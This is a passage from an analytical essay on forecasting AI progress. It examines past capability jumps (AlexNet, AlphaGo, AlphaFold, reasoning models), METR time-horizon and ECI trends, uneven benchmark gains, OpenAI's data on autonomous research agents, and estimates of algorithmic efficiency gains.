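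AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* sizes the jump at three, four or six years, depending on the scale. The figures can be reconstructed from the three winning scores:

| Scale | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to 2012 | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points of error | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3 years |
| Share of remaining errors removed (log scale) | 9% | 36% | 4 years |
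| Pictures labelled per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6 years |

On the first scale, for instance, 9.4 points is about four years of progress at 2.4 points a year. Subtracting the one year that had passed gives a jump of about three years. All three estimates depend on a single year of earlier progress. If the 2011 winner had scored 27%, the jump on the first scale would have been nearly eight years instead of three. The contest was also too new to establish a plateau, although researchers had been working on image recognition for much longer.

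In a 2013 email that Grace quotes, LeCun said AlexNet's result stunned everyone in computer vision. He credited its success to an old method, his own convolutional network, combined with a very efficient program for graphics chips. The researchers could train a model in about a week on one machine, so they could spend eight months trying improvements. ImageNet's supply of over a million labelled pictures also mattered. The pace of improvement changed after the jump too. By 2015 the best error rate was 3.6%, below the 5.1% of the better of two people who had tried the test.

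**Computer Go** had no long plateau before AlphaGo. Grace found in 2013 that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. (A stone is a unit of handicap. The weaker player starts with extra stones on the board.) Progress was uneven over shorter periods. In one series of matches against strong young players, the handicap that programs needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and didn't fall in another three.

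In March 2012, the Go program Zen beat a top-ranked professional after receiving a four-stone handicap. The best programs still needed about four stones in 2014, when Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, guessed that beating a top professional without a handicap might take another ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016.

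On Grace's trend, a program that needed four stones in March 2012 should have needed none by March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee. By AI Impacts' rules, the jump was therefore close to zero, because AlphaGo made up for two years of little progress. Measured from 2014 instead, AlphaGo gained four stones in two years, which put it two years ahead of the trend. That broadly agrees with Christiano's view that the jump was worth a few years at most. Both estimates are probably somewhat low, because they treat AlphaGo as only matching professionals when it beat them easily.

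More powerful hardware explains only part of the gain. DeepMind rated the single-machine version of AlphaGo at about 2,900, some 1,000 points above Crazy Stone. Grace's data suggest that doubling a Go program's computation added around 100 points, and less with each further doubling. An older program would therefore have needed at least ten doublings, or 1,000 times the computation, to close the gap. The main new component was a pair of neural networks, one that proposed good moves and one that judged positions. DeepMind trained them on human games and on AlphaGo's games against itself. Grace's survey also supports Christiano's point about the jump in effort, since individuals, pairs or university groups had written most earlier Go programs.

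Experts who followed the research had about a year's warning. In late 2014, two groups, one including DeepMind researchers, reported that neural networks could predict many of expert Go players' moves. The DeepMind group's network beat an established Go program in nearly every game without searching ahead.

**Protein structure** had the clearest plateau of the four. In a contest called CASP, held every two years since 1994, teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. A prediction scores 100 if every part of the protein is in the right place. For the hardest proteins, which resemble none with a known shape, the winning team's median score stayed at around 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored 58 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020.

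The size of AlphaFold 2's jump in years is almost impossible to state because it depends on the period used as the baseline. AlphaFold 2 gained 29 points in two years. At the previous two years' pace of 9 points a year, that gain would have taken a little over three years, so AlphaFold 2 was about one year early. At the 2006 to 2018 pace of only about 1.5 points a year, it was about 17 years early. There was no clear progress from 2006 to 2016, so with that baseline the jump has no meaningful size in years.

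AlphaFold 2 owed more to new ideas than to data or computation. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 known protein structures, which laboratories had published over several decades and any rival could download. Training took a few weeks and used a modest number of chips by the standards of large AI projects. DeepMind did have a large, well-paid team, which combined many components into one network that predicted a protein's shape from its sequence. The case supports Yudkowsky's claim that one company can be much better than its rivals at putting known pieces together.

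People had a chance to anticipate the second jump after the first AlphaFold's result in 2018. The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi suggested then that if progress continued at that pace, the problem might be more or less solved in two more contests, or four years, but it took only one contest.

These cases are famous because they jumped, so they can't show how often stalled tasks recover. Ott and colleagues' benchmark data are better evidence, and most of their curves with a long flat stretch had not jumped by the time the records ended. The four cases do show that experts' predictions of a long wait were weak evidence. Moore and Coulom knew their fields well, but both were judging the methods that led at the time. A better clue was that neural networks did well on a smaller test or a related task one to two years before they took the lead.

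The four jumps also all depended on large neural networks, so counting them as four independent breakthroughs would exaggerate how often researchers find something new. It may be more accurate to say that one general method became practical around 2010 and people then adapted it to different tasks. The jumps came at different times because each task needed its own data, design and investment.

### Reasoning models in September 2024

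In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Their release is a useful test case for measuring the size of a recent jump, because the ECI covers the periods before and after it.

The best ECI score rose from 125.8 in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, to 130.0 in June 2024, a gain of about 3.3 points a year. By September 2024 it was 136.6.

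size of the gain = (136.6 − 130.0) ÷ 3.3 = 2 years of earlier progress

Three months had passed, so the jump was about 1.75 years of progress by AI Impacts' method. That is far too small to count as even a moderate jump in its study, although developers and users noticed it immediately.

The estimate depends on a very short baseline with only two scores. If the true score in June 2024 had been 132, the earlier pace would have been nearly 5 points a year, the September gain would have been 4.6 points, and the jump would have shrunk to about eight months. The starting date probably also makes the earlier pace look slow. The baseline begins with the release of GPT-4, a big advance that rivals took about a year to match, so it covers the quiet period after one jump and stops just before the next.

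Researchers had known since 2022 that language models did better on arithmetic and logic problems when asked to reason step by step before answering. OpenAI added large-scale reinforcement learning, which suited mathematics and programming well. The method could also use far more computation, both in training and in answering each question, and developers had plenty available.

After the jump, scores also rose faster. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, 11 months after the first reasoning models, and scored 150. That is a gain of 13.4 points, or nearly 15 a year, more than four times the earlier pace. A forecaster who allowed for the jump but expected the old pace to resume would have predicted a best score of just under 140 for August 2025. That forecast would have been about 10 points too low, a larger error than missing the 6.6-point jump.

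## How unevenly AI tasks advance today

The faster pace that began with the first reasoning models has continued. By Epoch AI's figures, the best ECI score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or nearly 16 points a year. In November, Mowshowitz's *AI #195* put the newer GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index. Epoch AI measures the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's own version of the index, which includes tests it developed itself, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Epoch AI's 14 points and OpenAI's 16.4 cover different tests and periods, so the gap between them is weak evidence of a further speed-up.

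Progress on individual tasks has been much less even. Over roughly the same period, scores on some tests rose from near zero to near perfect, while OpenAI's agents still failed at three-quarters of one kind of programming work.

### The time-horizon trend and its limits

If five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, 14 points a year implies a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a doubling every 3.7 months. METR's direct measurements show a similar pace. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the January 2026 figures, calculated that horizons had recently doubled about every 3.5 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post forecast that the pace would fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used so much of developers' computing power that they could no longer scale up the training quickly.

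The slowdown had not clearly begun by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months and says recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal credits these figures to another news outlet, The Information, so they are less reliable than METR's own tables.

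Even well-informed forecasters expected slower progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made in January, before she had seen any of the year's new models. She expected the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and a horizon of one working week in November would match the top of her range.

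METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 hours to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). At one doubling every four months, going from the bottom of that range to the top would take more than a year. Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its ability ended. Adding longer tasks helps narrow the interval. When METR did so in January, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

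A few tasks can also have a large effect on measured progress. *How to game the METR plot* notes that one important range of task lengths contained only 14 tasks, many of them cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning projects. Solving one more of them raises the success rate in that range by 7 percentage points. OpenAI says it trains its coding models for these kinds of work. The resulting improvement can still be real, but this training is a reason to expect slower progress on work that developers have not trained their models to do.

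The trend also looks different at higher reliability. One reader of *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80% horizon had been flat after GPT-4, risen quickly as developers expanded reinforcement learning, and then returned to its earlier slope. The 50% horizon showed no such slowdown. Noise may explain the difference. Some METR staff suspected it had inflated the latest 50% figures. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

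### Tests that went from near zero to near the top

ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI. Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics test.

| Test | Early best score | Later best score | What changed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Under 10% (March 2025) | 77% (February 2026) | Nothing major |
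| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | 99.9% with different supporting software |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 50 problems became 43 after corrections |

The early ARC-AGI-2 figure comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC tests, and the later one from Google's announcement of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports the 0.5% score for Claude Opus 4.6. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored more than twice that.

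The foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both scores on the same day. A harness is the software around a model that shows it the problem, stores its notes and carries out its moves. The standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, gave 62.7%. The other, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing a long record of earlier moves, gave 99.9%. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. Comparing the 0.5% from March with the 99.9% mixes progress in models with a 37-point gain from the change of harness.

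The like-for-like rise is still much larger than the average trend would predict. Epoch AI's formula for benchmark scores gives a rough idea of its size. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI (0.21), going from 0.5% to 62.7% would take about 28 ECI points, or two years of progress at 14 points a year. The rise took a little over five months, in which the index might normally gain about seven points, enough to raise the score only to about 2%. The new test may have a steeper slope than the old one, or developers may have trained their models on similar games once the test was public. If neither is true, models improved much faster at this kind of task than they did on average.

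The corrections explain little of the rise in FrontierMath scores. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly and the early models had solved only sound ones, their 5% would equal about 9% on a clean test, far below GPT-6 Astra's 97.6%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that, after setting that score, GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

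### How marking creates plateaus and jumps

FrontierMath problems require many correct steps, but only the final answer counts. This kind of marking can turn steady improvement into a sudden jump, the effect behind Yudkowsky's main objection to the gradual view. For a task of ten steps that fail independently, the chance of success is:

success on the whole task = (success on each step)¹⁰

| Success on each step | Steps right, out of ten | All ten right |
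|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Between the 60% and 95% rows, errors halve with each row. The first halving adds 10 points to the last column and the third adds 25, even though the third gets only half a step more right on average. Progress would look fast at first and then slow on a test that gave partial credit, whereas all-or-nothing marking shows almost no progress and then a rapid rise.

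The same issue is central to a dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. One example is arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero across a wide range of sizes, then improved sharply at around 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

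Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from how the answers were marked. Their reasoning was the same as in the table, with the digits of an answer in place of steps. When they re-marked GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the right one, scores rose smoothly with model size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two kinds of marking. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the correct option as the most likely. By choosing a strict enough measure, they also made ordinary image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly.

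A small test can hide progress too. If a model solves one problem in a thousand, it has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 problems. A model that solves ten times as many would get about one right. On 10,000 problems, the two models would score about 10 and 100, which would make the improvement obvious.

Wei and colleagues had already considered whether exact-match marking hides gradual gains, but they doubted that it explained every jump, because some also appeared on multiple-choice tasks. Later work partly supports this doubt. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text. On several tests, performance stayed at the level of guessing until prediction error fell below a certain point, and then rose. The pattern remained with measures that gave partial credit.

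Some of these turning points can be predicted by giving small models additional training on a task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that this training made models begin to succeed at a smaller size, and that the pattern of their success helped predict when models without it would do so. In the best cases, the predictions worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation.

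The way tasks are marked therefore seems to explain many of the sudden jumps, though not all of them. To predict a jump, a forecaster has to choose a smoother measure in advance and know how it relates to success on the whole task. The strict measure is still the right one for some purposes. For example, a customer can't use a tax return with one wrong page out of ten until somebody finds and fixes that page.

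### Horizons differ between fields

METR's main trend covers software, so it can't show whether AI is advancing as quickly in other fields. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, July 2025) compared several of them, using nine existing benchmarks for which METR could find or estimate how long the tasks take humans.

Programming contests, mathematics contests and science questions had 50% horizons of between 50 minutes and more than 200 minutes, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. That gap is five to seven doublings, so at one doubling every four months, computer use was about two years behind the leading fields. Self-driving was improving more slowly and showed little sign of catching up. The distance that Tesla's system could drive between failures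 was doubling only every 20 months.

METR's analysts had to estimate how long many of the tasks take humans, and the scores come from models that are now well over a year old. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how widely fields can differ than of where any of them stands today. It also suggests that forecasters should distinguish fields that are behind but improving at the usual rate from fields that are improving more slowly. The first kind will reach a given level after a fairly predictable delay, while the second falls further behind every year.

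The November 2026 update looked at a different kind of unevenness, between tasks with checkable answers and tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the update's more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

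A score of zero useful designs, like a score of zero on a ten-step task, may not show how much the models would have to improve, because a design with one serious flaw could be as useless as one with ten. The score does show that METR's staff could not yet hand this part of their work to the models, even though the models had time horizons of about a week on software tasks.

Even in programming, passing an automatic check is easier than producing work that people accept. In March 2026, METR asked maintainers of software projects to review fixes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, also found that AI performed much worse on "messier", less structured tasks.

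Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that these shortcomings make the trend almost uninformative about the automation of real jobs. He points out that METR's tasks rarely involve other people or AI agents, scarce resources or costly mistakes, and objects to the small and unrepresentative group of people METR timed. These are good reasons not to treat a one-week horizon as the ability to do a week of someone's job, but weaker reasons to ignore the growth rate, because a test that is too easy in the same way every year can still register improvement. We would need data from real work to know whether AI has improved at the same rate there.

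### What OpenAI's agents can do alone

OpenAI published the most detailed data of this kind on 18 November 2026, in an update to its September report. It estimated how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks without human help and grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
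| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In seven months, the success rate doubled on the shorter tasks and almost tripled on the longer ones. But these averages combine very different kinds of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two of the figures in the next table, and OpenAI's summary gives the rest.

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
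|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments in which to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Broader categories show a similar pattern. From August to October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones, but only 43% of those that involved building research infrastructure, TechRadar reports.

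Success rates for monitoring runs, launching them and writing code to run the finished model average 46%. If failures were independent, a project that needed one task of each kind would succeed without help only about 7% of the time. Raising the success rate for monitoring from 79% to 100% would increase that to just under 9%, whereas raising the rate for writing the code from 25% to 79% would increase it to 22%.

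OpenAI warns that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in the tasks that researchers give to agents. For example, if half of all tasks were monitoring runs and half were serving code, the October rates would give an average of 52%. If researchers learned to give agents four monitoring tasks for every serving-code task, the average would rise to 68%, although no agent had improved. Researchers may also respond to a better agent by giving it harder work, which would hide some of its improvement. OpenAI's figures can't separate these effects, because nobody gave each month's agents the same tasks.

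Agents can be very useful even when they need human help. In OpenAI's September report, which covered January to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. When OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents, the median answers were 40% of their team's people or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. These figures show how highly researchers value the agents, but they don't measure how much the agents speed up research.

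People still supply most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) describes what researchers told OpenAI about its two latest large models. For GPT-6 Astra, staff who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every main idea and said AI had helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the idea was his own but only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and in safety monitoring credited people with all the main ideas behind both models.

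This evidence is limited and comes from people's memories of who thought of what. The shift between two models released a few months apart is still interesting, because researchers say their clearest advantage over AI is in choosing ideas. One researcher who felt sure of this advantage had no confidence that it would last.

### Naam's argument about real work

Two days after OpenAI's update, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that such data contradict both METR's trend and forecasts like AI 2027. He estimates that the 80% time horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, is only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The horizons predicted from ECI scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI, at nearly nine hours, and 41 times as long for Google. The original AI 2027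 scenario's prediction is more than 100 times too high by the same measure.

Naam also says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This is the more important claim. If the horizon on real tasks were 33 times shorter but doubled every four months, it would reach today's benchmark level in about 20 months. But if the horizon on real tasks is growing much more slowly, the benchmark trend is a poor guide to when AI will do real research alone.

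Part of the 33-fold gap probably comes from a difference in units, since METR timed people who were new to the code. Naam accepts that experts in a field might be up to ten times as fast, but replies that his gaps are larger. If OpenAI's task lengths refer to its own experienced researchers, though, the 33-fold gap should first be divided by ten. That leaves a gap of about 3.3 times, which is less than two doublings, or about six months of progress at METR's pace.

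The choice of an 80% success rate also makes the gap look larger. Fitting METR's S-shaped curve to the two success rates in OpenAI's October figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, about eight times shorter. This rough estimate treats the two groups of tasks as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale. On METR's own tasks, the 80% horizon was only four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. Success on OpenAI's tasks therefore falls more gradually as they get longer, which suggests that many failures have little to do with length.

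One likely reason is that some tasks are impossible, because the researcher described them badly or a tool is broken. Naam raised his OpenAI figure to allow for this, and says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions. He also had OpenAI's monthly results for a wider range of task lengths, which should give a better estimate than a curve through two points. But the two-point curve still shows how sensitive an 80% horizon is to the share of impossible tasks.

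| Share of tasks impossible for any agent | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October | 50% horizon, March | 50% horizon, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 1.2 hours | 4.1 hours |

In the first row, the 80% horizon hardly grows, as Naam says, and would take about 19 months to double. The 50% horizon doubles every five months, close to METR's trend. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible in both months, then after adjusting for them the 80% horizon would double about every six months and the 50% horizon about every four. Without the adjustment, an agent would need to complete every feasible task to score 80%, so its 80% horizon would stay low however much it improved.

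A fifth is probably too high for a company whose researchers use these agents all day, but a tenth seems plausible. The true growth rate at 80% could then be anywhere between Naam's slow estimate and roughly the benchmark trend. The changing mix of tasks adds uncertainty in both directions.

Naam's strongest point is that a one-week horizon on a graph is not evidence that OpenAI can hand its agents a week of research and expect the result to be right. It is much less certain that AI is improving slowly at real work. OpenAI estimates that the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents complete alone rose by 22 percentage points in seven months. Google has published figures for only one period, so they can't show a growth rate.

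The commentator Richard Hanania uses Naam's chart in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* as evidence that extrapolating benchmark graphs can mislead. He was answering a critic who had cited METR's horizons, the ECI and another benchmark to argue that transformative AI was close. On the other side, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving almost twice as fast as before, but that estimate also rests on tasks that are easy to check.

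Companies could settle much of this by saving a few hundred real requests from their researchers, removing the impossible ones, and giving the same set to each new model. People who know the projects would need to time the tasks and judge the results. Models would eventually score near the maximum, as on any other test, but until then a rise in scores could not be caused by researchers choosing different work.

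## Whether efficiency gains come from a few large innovations

Benchmark scores and time horizons measure how much AI systems have improved, but not what improved them. Part of the gain comes from training with more computation, and part from better algorithms and data. A sudden jump is more likely if most of the software gains came from a handful of ideas than if they came from hundreds of small improvements, because the next big idea might cause one. Experiments published since late 2025 suggest that a handful of ideas produced most of the measured gains in algorithms, but that much of the benefit arrived gradually.

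### Estimating an efficiency gain

To compare an old method with a new one, researchers use each to train models with several amounts of computation and fit a curve to each set of results. They then compare how much computation the two methods need to reach the same performance.

The curve is usually a scaling law of the form error = a × C^(−b), where C is training computation. Suppose both methods have a b of 0.05, but the new method's a is 10% lower, so its error is 10% lower at any amount of computation. To match that error with the old method, a developer would need about 8 times as much computation, since (1 ÷ 0.9)^(1 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 8.2. Because the curves are so flat, small differences in error correspond to large differences in computation, and mismeasuring the error by 1% would change the estimated gain by about 22%. If the new method also has a higher b, its efficiency gain grows with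 C.

### Estimates from 2020 to 2026

Hernandez and Brown (2020), then at OpenAI, re-implemented 15 popular image-recognition models and found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. It halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew 1.7x a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that how much progress is attributed to algorithms depends on the performance target. Early models could have reached an easier target with a little more computation, which would have made the newer algorithms look less important. They might never have reached a much harder one, so nearly all the progress would have been attributed to algorithms.

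Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided relying on one target by fitting a single formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023:

error = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

They assumed that better algorithms make each parameter and each word of training text more useful by a fixed percentage every year. Training computation is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text, so the two gains multiply. For example, if the effective number of parameters doubles every 24 months and the effective amount of text doubles every 12, effective compute doubles every 8. Their actual estimate was also about 8 months (with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14), which is usually quoted as 3x a year.

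The estimate assumes steady progress because it uses a fixed percentage. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula, including some in which the exponents α and β could change, and those fitted the data almost as well. They therefore couldn't tell from the data whether researchers had made many small improvements or a few that changed the slope of the curve. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could distort the result badly if, for example, the developers with the most computation also had the best algorithms.

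Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured models on the capability scale behind the ECI instead of by prediction error. They estimated how much capability rises with computation within a family of similar models, and attributed any further improvement to software. Their main estimate of software progress, 6x a year, depends heavily on the 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama that they used to estimate the effect of computation.

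In December 2025, Aaron Scher of the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published much higher estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He found gains of 16x to 60x a year, depending on how he averaged the data, and settled on 20x as his overall view. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, gave a best guess of 10x in Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026, but suggested that he might easily change it.

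| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | None |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models' prediction error | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (recalculated later) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores | 6x | 2x to 50x |
| Scher, 2025 | Catching up with earlier models | 20x | 2x to 200x |
| Anson Ho's guess, 2026 | All stages of training | 10x | 2x to 50x |

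The estimates measure different things, so the rise from 1.7x to 20x doesn't show that progress accelerated. The later estimates include at least some gains from training after the first stage, such as teaching models to reason at length. The ranges are also so wide that 3x a year is compatible with all of them.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Catch-up progress is the fall in the computation needed to repeat something an earlier model has done. Frontier progress is the extra capability that better software gives to the largest training runs. Forecasters need the frontier rate to estimate how soon AI will reach a new level of capability, and can use the catch-up rate to estimate how quickly other developers can reach an existing one.

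Scher used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, to measure how fast later models matched earlier ones with less computation. For each five-point step on the index, he fitted a line to the models that had reached it with less computation than any before them. The computation needed fell by about 2x to 30,000x a year, depending on the step. The 30,000x line began with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same step with much less computation, and Scher grants that algorithms hadn't improved that much in a week. When a critic objected to including Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, a very large model from Meta, Scher removed both. The weighted average fell from 57x to 44x a year, but the median stayed at 16x, so the median is probably the better guide.

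Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba give some support to a high rate of efficiency gains. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training computation. At that pace, the training computation needed for the same performance would fall about 40-fold in a year. But the saving comes partly from the newer model reasoning at length before it answers, which uses more computation after training.

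Followers also have help that the leader lacked. They know that the goal is achievable, and they can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a language model called BERT and needed only 3% of its training computation. Producing DistilBERT from scratch would take 103% of BERT's training computation, because BERT has to be trained first, so the 33x saving applies only once BERT exists. Distillation therefore greatly reduces the computation needed to reproduce existing abilities but does little to help the leading developer go beyond its own best model.

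Whether followers are closing the gap also depends on the measure. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that if developers' effective compute keeps growing exponentially, even at different rates, their scores will eventually converge on any test with a maximum score. On a measure with no maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete, the leader can stay ahead indefinitely.

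### What produced the gains

At a high estimate of 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as those of OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. That would be odd, because the two models have fairly similar designs.

The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the innovations behind this gain.

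They began by replacing modern parts of a small Transformer with older ones and measuring how much more computation it needed to reach a fixed error. The parts included the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the network's parameters), the way the model represents word order, and the method for keeping its internal signals in a stable range. Most changes made less than a 2x difference. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the move to the Transformer itself, gave 21.7x, but a model with every improvement was only 7.9 times as efficient as one with none. Some improvements presumably solve the same problem, so they help less when combined.

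Gundlach and colleagues next compared the Transformer with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads text one word at a time. They trained models of each design in a range of sizes on the same web text, up to 20.5 million parameters for the LSTM and 29 million for the Transformer. The exponent b in the scaling law was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. A Transformer without its post-2017 improvements had an exponent of 0.089, which suggests that those improvements hardly changed the exponent.

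The researchers then extended these curves to the much larger training runs of 2017 and 2023. They estimated that the Transformer's advantage was about 77x at the scale of 2017. By 2023, when a notable model took about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train, even an early-style Transformer would have had a 352x advantage.

They used published formulas to calculate the effect of one more change. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed with a model called Chinchilla that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. Switching from the first rule to the second at the 2023 scale would have cut the computation needed by a factor of 3.7.

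| Source of the gain | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and text | 3.7x | 16% |
| Other improvements counted | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, each one's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total gain. The Transformer's share is log 352 ÷ log 3,360, or 72%. (The three gains multiply to slightly more than 3,360 because of rounding, and dividing the total by the two smaller gains gives 349x for the Transformer.) The other gains combined amount to less than 10x in 11 years.

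The 22,000x estimate is about 6.5 times the 3,360x total. Gundlach and colleagues think the gap could come from better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, many small innovations they didn't count, or errors in their own extrapolation. The extrapolation errors could be large, because they used curves from small models to estimate savings at scales about 10,000 times larger or more. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller than they measured, the total falls to 485x, and if it is 25% larger, the total rises to 35,860x. LSTMs may also scale better than they found, since researchers have spent far less time learning how to train large ones. The two largest innovations still account for most of the gain across this range, so the finding that progress was concentrated is more reliable than the total.

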